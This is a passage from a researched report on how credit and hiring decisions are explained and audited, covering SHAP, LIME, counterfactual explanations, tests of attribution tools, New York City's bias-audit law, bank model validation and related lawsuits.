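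Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss reasons for a decision. If either of two bad features is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear as a reason. The official rules require the principal reasons but do not define how to rank the parts of a joint effect.

### How SHAP and TreeSHAP estimate the values

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley values to a model's prediction. In its original form, v(S) is the model's expected output when an analyst knows only the applicant's values for the features in S. The analyst averages over the other features using a set of background records, rather than a single baseline person. A SHAP value is a feature's contribution to the output, so it is negative when the feature lowers the score.

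For a linear model with independent features, this produces the same answer as the simple shortfall. Write the model as b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, and let μₖ be the mean of feature k in the background records. A feature outside S contributes bₖμₖ to the expected output, and once it joins S it contributes bₖxₖ. No other term changes, because knowing one independent feature tells the analyst nothing about the others. The square bracket in Shapley's formula therefore equals bₖ(xₖ − μₖ) for every group S, and since the fractions add up to 1, the average is the same:

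$$\phi_k = b_k\,(x_k - \mu_k)$$

This is the coefficient multiplied by the distance from the mean. If the background records are the approved applicants' records, SHAP applied to the original formula gives −1.8, −0.7 and −0.5, the first set of shortfalls with minus signs. So choosing the background records is another way of choosing the baseline.

Credit features are rarely independent. People who use most of their credit limit have often paid late, so someone who learns that the applicant uses 90% would also expect a recent late payment. One version of SHAP accounts for this correlation, which shifts part of the late payment's effect to credit use. Another version draws the unknown features independently of the known ones. This keeps the simple formula for linear models, but it can require scoring combinations of values that hardly any real person has, and a complex model may be unreliable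 on those combinations.

An exact calculation is out of the question for a model with hundreds of features. One common estimate, Kernel SHAP, uses a sample of the possible groups. It fills in the missing features from background records, runs the model and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from which features were present. A group of s features gets a weight proportional to

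$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The regression coefficients approach the Shapley values as the sample grows. The weights are largest for very small and very large groups, where the effect of one feature is easiest to isolate. With ten features, a group of one feature has 70 times the weight of a group of five.

TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly by using the structure of trees. For a given group S, it follows the branch that matches the applicant's value wherever a tree splits on a feature in S. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. Many groups follow the same branches, so instead of processing each group separately, the algorithm sends all of them down the tree together and records only what proportion of the groups of each size reach each branch. Its running time grows with the number of end points and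 the square of the tree's depth, rather than doubling with each feature. It then adds the values from all the trees, as Shapley's last condition allows.

Grouping is harder with these values than with shortfalls from a linear model. Geng and colleagues split home ownership into four yes-or-no columns (mortgage, own, rent and other), then added the four SHAP values into one. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that such a sum does not always equal the Shapley value the group would get if it were treated as a single unit. In the example with the overdue accounts, the three separate values add up to 4.55, while the group's value is 4.48. The difference is small there, but a lender that wants exact values for its reason codes should define the groups before calculating the values.

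### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on each and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple linear model to the results and presents the coefficients as the explanation, rather than dividing up a score gap.

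On the lender's original formula, LIME would recover −3, 0.02 and 0.1, because the model is already linear. These slopes describe the effect of a one-unit change, so their order depends on the units. When the late payment is measured in months, its slope of 0.02 is smaller than history's 0.1, but in years its slope is 0.24, which is larger. A lender would still need a baseline to turn the slopes into reasons.

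The interaction also makes LIME's explanation depend on how widely the altered copies are spread around the applicant. If all the copies use more than 80% of their limit and paid late within 12 months, they all incur the extra loss of 1.0, and LIME treats it as part of the constant. If the copies are spread more widely, some avoid the loss and the slopes change. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for refusals because an approved applicant may be too far from a refused one for a straight-line fit around the latter to describe the difference.

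### Searching for a different outcome

For a counterfactual explanation, the lender searches for the smallest change to the applicant's features that would bring her score up to the cut-off. This avoids ranking causes. Under the original formula, if only her credit use could change, it would have to fall from 90% to just under 37%. If only her credit history could change, it would have to reach 20 years. Changing the late payment alone would not be enough, since even the maximum of 60 months would leave her score at −0.6.

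If several features can change, the lender has to decide how to compare a change in months with a change in years. Suppose it measures each change as a share of the feature's full range and looks for the shortest straight-line distance. The closest approved profile then has 57% credit use, 18 months since the late payment and 8.4 years of history. She can't reach that combination by waiting, because one feature needs eight more months and another needs more than four more years. If the lender instead adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, the search changes only her credit use and again gives just under 37%. A usable search has to exclude impossible combinations and account for what people can do.

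The closest approved profile can also serve as a baseline. Her shortfalls against it are 1.0 for credit use, 0.2 for the late payment and 0.4 for history, so credit use is again the first reason. This profile and the average applicant just above the cut-off are both close to the approval line, but using them as baselines produces different first reasons.

Trees create another problem for a search because their output changes in steps. A small change may have no effect until it crosses a threshold, where the score can jump. Nair and colleagues object that two nearly identical people on opposite sides of a threshold can differ in score by as much as two people who are far apart, and that a lender can't justify this to an applicant. They recommend models whose output changes smoothly and always in the expected direction, so that more overdue accounts never improve a score. In their simulation,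 a neural network whose output could move only in the expected direction ranked new cases slightly better than one without this constraint.

### Testing the tools on lending models

Several companies sell software that applies these methods. The nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested tools from seven of them, along with open-source tools. Blattner and colleagues first published the results in April 2022. The models to be explained ranged from a logistic regression to boosted trees and a neural network with hundreds of features. The researchers trained them on US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. They selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 10%, treated them as refused and asked each company for the four main drivers of each refusal.

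The correct reasons weren't known for the real data, so Blattner and colleagues tested faithfulness indirectly in two ways. First, they improved the four named features and checked whether this lowered the predicted risk more than improving random features or closely correlated ones. Second, they found applicants with similar values on the named features and checked whether the model would refuse them too. Some tools did well on both tests, even for the complex models, while others did no better than choosing features at random.

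The successful tools all used a version of SHAP and picked the features that had raised the predicted risk most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP values by size and ignored the sign, worked well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. A feature that helps an applicant can have a large SHAP value, so a tool that ignores the sign may report it as a reason for refusal. The first test would penalise that mistake, because improving a feature that already helps an applicant rarely lowers the risk much further. The successful tools also mostly agreed with one another, especially after the researchers accounted for correlated features.

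The companies had less success when the researchers asked them for changes that could get each applicant approved within 12 months. For complex models, the suggested changes often failed to reverse the refusal unless the researchers allowed many changes or unrealistically big ones. Each feature in such a model has only a small effect, so the four features with the largest effects may account for little of the gap. The study could not test the last step towards a notice, which is matching features to reason codes, because the data provider had hidden the names of some features.

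In October 2026, Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and wrote the rule for default themselves, so that they could check computed reasons against a known rule. They trained boosted trees on the records, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants and calculated grouped Shapley values for 400 refusals in each of five simulations. The baseline was 50 randomly chosen applicants who had only just passed. When they replaced the trained model with the true rule, the leading reason stayed the same for 93% of refusals. When they kept the model but chose the 50 most similar applicants from the same narrow band, the leading reason changed for 32%. A lender with an accurate model could therefore follow the advice to choose a baseline close to the approval line and still change the leading reason for about a third of refusals by changing how it samples that baseline.

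In an extreme case from the study, an applicant had one seriously overdue account and used 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. Compared with the random 50 applicants, who also used 53% on average, credit use explained none of the refusal and the overdue account was the main reason. Compared with the 50 most similar applicants, who had all missed payments but used only 27%, credit use was the main reason. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet in the comparison with the random 50, the length of the credit history counted noticeably towards the refusal. The simulated rule favoured shorter histories among people who used a lot of their credit, so the calculation was right about the model. A lender could accurately list "length of credit history" among the reasons, and Regulation B wouldn't require it to explain that the history was too long.

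## How reliable are computed reasons for small models?

A lender can do the arithmetic correctly and still give an applicant a misleading reason. Several of the causes appear even in rules with two features, so model size can't explain them.

### Two rules with identical attributions

Suppose one lender refuses applicants only if they have both high credit use and a recent late payment (Rule A), and another refuses them if they have either (Rule B). Both lenders refuse the applicant with 90% credit use and a late payment ten months ago, because she has both problems.

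In the Shapley calculation, a refusal is 1 and an approval is 0. The baseline is an applicant with neither problem, whom both lenders approve. The refused applicant's values for the two features can replace the baseline's in either order, and the table shows what each replacement adds.

| Order | Rule A: credit use | Rule A: late payment | Rule B: credit use | Rule B: late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
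| Credit use first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Late payment first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rule A attributes the whole refusal to whichever problem comes last, and Rule B to whichever comes first, but the averages are identical. Yet if she pays down her card, the lender with Rule A approves her, while the lender with Rule B still refuses her because of the late payment. Shapley values divide a past refusal among the problems behind it, but they don't identify "recourse", the term researchers use for a change a person can make that would reverse a decision.

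A lender could tell the two rules apart by also reporting what each problem adds when it is considered last, which is 1 under Rule A and 0 under Rule B. Sudjianto and Burakov describe the same pattern in evidence about default. If a credit file records the same missed payment twice, each record gets half the Shapley value, as does each of two features that are informative only in combination. Removing one of the duplicate records loses no information, whereas removing one of the two combined features loses all the information they provide.

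Each problem is necessary for the refusal under Rule A and sufficient for it under Rule B. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes a similar distinction between counterfactual explanations, and finds that nearly all existing tools produce just one kind of sufficient reason.

### What an attribution leaves open

The same gap between attribution and recourse can appear with a single feature. Suppose one model's score falls steadily by 1.8 as credit use rises from 30% to 90%, while another's falls by 1.8 between 30% and 40% and then stays flat. With a baseline of 30%, the applicant's credit use of 90% has an attribution of 1.8 in both models. If she cuts it to 80%, her score rises by 0.3 in the first model and doesn't change in the second.

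Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result that covers every method with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, each feature must get the attribution it would get if the model contained only that feature's effect. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the applicant.

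For any such method, and for any combination of attribution and model behaviour near the applicant's value, some model has both. The proof keeps the model fixed near her value and changes it further away, where some of the baseline lies, until the attribution equals the chosen number. A model in which slightly lower credit use would help her can therefore have the same SHAP value as one in which it would hurt her. Someone who sees only the attribution isn't guaranteed to do better than chance at telling which model she faces.

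The theorem has three conditions. The feature must be continuous, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values. Some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes in question. The type of model must be flexible enough to include functions made of joined straight lines, as neural networks are. The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which these attributions do recover how the model behaves.

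A theorem about all possible models may not describe the ones people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested how well explanation methods could predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data.

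The FinRegLab study, in which the SHAP-based tools did well on lending models, improved four features together, while Bilodeau and colleagues asked about the direction of the effect of a small change in one feature. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. SHAP may identify the features that count against an applicant fairly well but predict poorly whether a modest improvement would help her.

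Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing its input and running it again. In one of their examples, an analyst wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms. Running a small scoring model that many times is practical.

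A lender can also restrict the model so that higher credit use never raises a score. Cutting credit use then never lowers a score, but the restriction doesn't determine how much it helps, if at all. Both models in the credit-use example satisfy this restriction, yet in one of them cutting use to 80% brings no benefit.

### When methods disagree

Analysts often run several explanation methods on the same decision and get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had encountered such conflicts. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

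Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each, whom a tool called COMPAS had rated for risk of reoffending. Another covered 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features each. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods tended to disagree more on the loan data.

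When the researchers showed 25 people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, about a third of the reasons given were that one explanation matched intuition better. Choosing this way favors the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, LIME's slopes and the shortfalls against a baseline can rank the same features differently because they measure different things.

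Recent studies of credit data still find such conflicts. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A notice with room for four reasons could therefore include home ownership under LIME but not under SHAP. *XALIGN* (2026) recommends presenting such disagreements as areas of uncertainty. This is sensible advice for an analyst, but a US lender still has to state specific principal reasons.

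Testing the explanations for faithfulness may not resolve the question, because the tests can conflict too. One common test keeps only the features an explanation names and checks whether the result stays the same. Another removes those features and checks whether the result changes. Under Rule B, a notice that names only high credit use passes the first test and fails the second. Under Rule A, the results are reversed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests and a third can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of test should be justified by the purpose of the explanation.

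A lender can at least choose its method, baseline and test before it sees the refusals, and record why it chose them. This prevents it from picking the most convenient reason in each case, though it could still choose badly. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Agreement would make notices more consistent, but the methods could all attribute half of a refusal to each problem without showing whether the lender used Rule A or Rule B.

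### Another run, or another model

Even one method can give different reasons for the same refusal. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the person fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background records. For a neural network trained on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features each, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On the smaller German loan dataset, the usual top feature ranked first about 96% of the time.

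The attributions barely changed, so the explanations looked stable when measured by overall change. But when several features have nearly equal attributions, even a slight change can reorder them. This reordering also occurred for some confident predictions.

A lender can remove this variation by fixing the background sample, but the resulting reason may not be the best one. Hwang and colleagues replaced the sample with a small set of typical records. The results varied much less between runs, but the top three features often differed from those computed with the full training data. They recommend running the calculation several times and reporting how much the results vary.

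Retraining the model can also change the computed reasons. People who use most of their credit often pay late, so a model that relies mainly on credit use may predict repayment as well as one that relies mainly on late payments. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film about four conflicting accounts of a crime (*Can we Agree?*, 2023). *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models for each of 81 datasets and found that the models ranked some features very differently. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this research, reports that equally good models often produce conflicting attributions.

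Each of these conflicting reasons can be faithful to its own model. US law requires the factors the lender actually scored, so a notice based on the model in use can be accurate. But the applicant would have received a different reason if the developer had kept another, equally good model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a lender has two equally accurate models, but one relies more on accounts overdue in the past six months and the other on accounts overdue in the past year. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model. A stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete one can't leave the two features tied. The lender can avoid this conflict by giving up completeness, for example by merging the two features into "overdue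 accounts" before ranking.

### Hiding a biased model

LIME and SHAP run the model on altered records, many of which don't resemble any real person. A lender that wants to hide the true reasons for its decisions can exploit this.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models with a detector that classified each record as real or altered. Records classified as real went to a biased rule that used only race or sex, and the rest went to a harmless rule. On the German loan data, the biased rule used the applicant's sex, and the harmless one used the loan rate as a percentage of income. LIME ranked the harmless feature as the most important for 91% of the test applicants. SHAP did not rank sex first for 85% of them.

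The disguise worked less well against SHAP. The model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased rule for only 80% of the test applicants, compared with 100% for the model built to fool LIME. Slack and colleagues also found that models designed to fool LIME did not work against SHAP.

The attack still succeeds against these methods. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) recreated it for credit and criminal justice models, and in nine of ten experiments LIME or SHAP ranked the sensitive feature most important in at most 5% of cases. A simpler trick may also work. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that just grouping a feature's values into ranges can make the feature look less important, which could help a lender play down its use of age.

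Explanations of this kind are therefore weak evidence that a company's model is unbiased when the company has something to hide. Counting real decisions by sex would have exposed the German model at once, because a rule that uses only sex approves everyone of one sex and nobody of the other.

### What the applicant can change

An honest and accurate reason may still be of little use to the person who receives it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that both kinds of explanation depend on assumptions about people's lives that lenders rarely justify.

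One assumption is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a model uses income and time in the current job, and a lender tells a rejected applicant to earn $5,000 more. If he moves to a better-paid job, his income rises but his time in the job resets to zero, so the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise, both features improve, and he may need less than the extra $5,000. The advice is correct only if everything else stays the same, which neither option allows.

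To compare changes in different features, lenders usually rely on the spread of values in their own data. A year of employment might count the same as $5,000 of income at one lender and $10,000 at another, so the two could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for that person. A lender also can't know what else a change would affect, such as the health insurance that comes with a new job.

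These objections apply most directly to counterfactual explanations, which are meant to give practical advice. Principal reasons can instead serve to justify a decision, in which case the applicant may most need to know about a feature she can't change. Barocas and colleagues warn that by mentioning only the easiest changes, a lender could conceal that its decision depended largely on a fixed characteristic such as race.

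Advice can also become outdated when lenders retrain their models. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal that lenders treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise and approve anyone who makes the recommended changes, even if the model has since changed. This would protect applicants, but lenders would have to honour old advice even after a recession had made the same borrowers riskier.

In some models, a change also helps an applicant only up to a point. A model might score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so an applicant who stays longer than advised could end up worse off. Requiring an increase in each feature to always move the score in the same direction would solve this problem. However, the lender could still base its advice on whichever loan earns it the most, and the changes that qualify someone for an expensive loan may not qualify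 her for a cheap one.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions and suggested giving people several different ones. An applicant could then choose among them based on her own circumstances, and the lender wouldn't have to collect details of her health or family to tailor its advice. But each extra explanation reveals more of the model, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that companies will adopt a method that gives away their intellectual property.

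## What do audits of lending and hiring models check?

Audits of lending and hiring models mostly examine a company's procedures and the model's results for groups of people, not the reason for any one decision. New York City's hiring law requires a count of the candidates who advance, by sex and race. US bank regulators want banks to test whether a credit model is well designed and predicts repayment accurately.

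### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of this "bias audit" on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

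The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation. Under the city's rules, though, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The size of the model makes no difference. A language model that ranks CVs is covered if its ranking counts for more than any other criterion, but not if recruiters give an interview equal weight. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered, and outsiders can rarely check.

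The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states in its FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the city does not approve auditors. A vendor may commission the audit of its own tool. Several employers can then rely on one audit of their pooled data, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely on it without contributing any data.

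### How the impact ratio works

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.67 |

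The women's ratio is below 0.8, a common benchmark known as the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, which generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of "adverse impact". The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has called it a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

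If a tool scores people, the auditor instead calculates a scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers, who are the most likely to be selected. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 30 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the impact ratio is 0.33.

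The auditor must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal disparities that the separate ratios miss. In the city's own example of a CV screening tool, women have a ratio of 0.979 and no racial group is below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.789. That ratio is sensitive to small changes because the group is small. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Because they make up less than 2% of the applicants, the auditor could leave out their ratio, the only one in the example below 0.8. The summary would still have to include a justification for the omission and the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

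Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. The audit leaves these people out of the ratios and just reports how many there were. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how much difference they could make. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x more people of unknown group applied, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

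$$\frac{s}{a+x} \;\leq\; \text{selection rate} \;\leq\; \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unknown people belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. With 50 people of unknown sex in the example, the women's rate could be from 16% to 36%. The men's rate is 30%, so the impact ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.20.

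### What employers have published

Early evidence suggested that few employers were publishing audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched employers' websites and job pages as an applicant might, each spending up to 30 minutes per assigned employer. They searched in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers.

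These figures don't show what share of employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have hidden the audit well. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study's term for this situation is "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that some employers comply but can't show that any of the others do not.

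Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. A low ratio on a public website could help a rejected applicant sue, while the penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. This could be because employers withheld the worst audits, or because most of the tools produce similar results across groups.

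Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits, published by early November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a single audit can contain more than a dozen ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53%.

The researchers' more serious finding was that 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. In the audits that disclosed how many people this affected, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the unlikely worst case that every unknown applicant belonged to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a large share of the results that employers were publishing.

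Other audits had little connection with the employer's own hiring. About 16% of the reports used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records, and at least one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In pooled audits, readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to include results from the same analyses.

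### The Comptroller's recheck

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results on 2 December 2025. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and conducted about a fifth of those in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

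The recheck found 17 potential violations, but nobody has established how many were real. All 32 companies had published something, so the recheck provides no evidence about employers that published no audit.

According to Hoodline (2026), a local news site, the city had relied mainly on complaints to find offenders and had received only two. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But the low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know the employer used.

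Lack of expertise may explain part of the difference between one problem and 17. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The city's technology office could have helped, but the department did not consult it on the reviews.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to check that employers renew their audits each year and to ask for demonstrations of tools. It refused to commit to looking for violations when no one has complained, or to fully investigating the ones the Comptroller had found.

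It has since changed leadership. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, describes a more aggressive commissioner with a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of the commissioner's early priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

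### How banks validate credit models

Bank regulators worry that a bad model will lose the bank money, so they want the bank to test it, a process known as validation. From 2011 the standard reference was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7, which divided validation into evaluating the model's design, continuing to monitor the model, and comparing its predictions with outcomes. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, which keeps the same three parts.

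Reviewers begin with the model's design, including its assumptions and the choice of data. For the simple scoring model with three features, they might ask why each extra month since a late payment adds the same 0.02 to the score, whether it is the 3rd month or the 51st. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* suggests measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models when the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate. This is one point where auditors can use feature attributions, whose weaknesses can then affect the audit.

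In outcomes analysis, staff compare the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers a 90% chance of repaying, about 900 should have repaid. If only 800 did, the model overestimates how likely such borrowers are to repay, and the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. As part of monitoring, staff repeat such checks as products, customers and the economy change.

This comparison works much better for approvals than for refusals. The model gave the applicant who uses 90% of her credit limit a 17% chance of repaying. The lender refused her, so it will never see whether she would have repaid this loan. It may later learn from a credit bureau how she handled another lender's loan, but that loan may differ in size and interest rate. A model that wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant can therefore look accurate on the loans the lender made.

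The new guidance is less demanding than the old. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 leaves the timing to the bank. Regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, but regulators can still act if a bank's poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, including language models, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the federal regulator of national banks, said that a public request for information on banks' use of these systems would come "in the near future". On 9 July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

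Validation also doesn't test for discrimination, since a model could predict repayment well and still refuse one group far more often than another. The OCC bulletin withdrew a 1997 document whose appendix had covered both compliance issues in credit scoring and the bank's financial safety.

### Comparing groups after the Regulation B change

Lenders also compared groups because they risked liability for disparate impact. The official interpretations of Regulation B used to give the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. Such a rule applies to everyone but might exclude more women than men. Under the effects test, that could be illegal unless the lender could show that the income requirement was related to creditworthiness. Even then, a challenger could argue that another rule would serve the lender equally well and exclude fewer women. To defend its model, a lender had to know its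 approval rates by group and have some idea of the alternatives.

Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B no longer imposes liability for unequal outcomes alone. It still forbids intentional discrimination, so a lender can't deliberately use postcodes as a substitute for race. Intent is hard to prove, because unequal approval rates can support a claim of intent but don't establish it.

Other laws still cover unintentional discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, covers them, and some states have their own rules for credit. In hiring, federal law allows disparate impact claims over race, sex and age. A lender with customers in many states therefore still has reason to calculate impact ratios. But an applicant refused a credit card has lost the main federal rule under which those ratios alone could count against the lender. The Supreme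 Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, so a court could still rule that it does, whatever the regulation says.

### What the Workday and Eightfold suits could reveal

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over evidence that no audit law makes them publish. Derek Mobley sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023, alleging that its software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. He says employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 the judge let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which matters because Local Law 144 puts no duties on vendors. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

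To prove disparate impact, the applicants need to show how Workday's tools treated older and younger people. The case could force the company to hand over results by age across many employers, along with evidence of which factors its tools use. In July 2025 the judge already ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on AI features from HiredScore, a company it had bought. But courts often keep this kind of evidence confidential, so the applicants' lawyers may see much more than the public does.

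Two job applicants sued Eightfold in California in January 2026, arguing that its assessments of candidates are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. This claim doesn't require them to show bias. If they win, an employer would have to give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it, and she could dispute mistakes in it. That would narrow the gap that federal law leaves in hiring.

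Even so, she might not learn why she ranked low. The Act lets a reporting company omit scores and predictions from the file a person requests. The employer's copy might include the score, but a score and a list of her past jobs wouldn't show which job, if any, had lowered it.

### One applicant in the totals

In the example with the impact ratio of 0.67, the tool selected 40 women and rejected 160. If it had selected women at the same rate as men, it would have selected 60. The audit shows this shortfall of 20 women but can't identify them among the 160. It also doesn't show that sex caused the shortfall, because the women who applied may have had less of the experience the job required.

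A ratio of 1.00 between women's and men's selection rates does not show that the tool treated each applicant fairly. The tool might mark down women with career gaps and favour other women for an unrelated reason, which could leave the two rates equal. A rejected woman with a career gap would then have a real grievance that nobody could detect from the published table.

She can use the ratio to show that the tool deserves a closer look, and perhaps to help persuade a court to order one. To learn whether the gap in her career changed the outcome, someone would have to edit that detail in her application and run the tool again.

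## Which parts of its input did a large model rely on?

An auditor can easily edit one detail and run the tool again when the details have names, as the three numbers in the lender's scoring model did. The same applicant's letter might have 20 sentences and 400 tokens, none of them labelled "credit use" or "late payment". To find out what led a language model to recommend refusal, the auditor has to decide how to divide up the letter, which number to explain and what it means for part of it to be absent.

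### Units, outputs and absence

A unit of input can be as small as a token or as large as a document. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses sentences. Tokens often mean little by themselves, but a sentence may contain more than one fact, such as a late payment and the illness that caused it. The best unit for an adverse action notice would be a fact, but then someone has to find every place where the input states or implies it.

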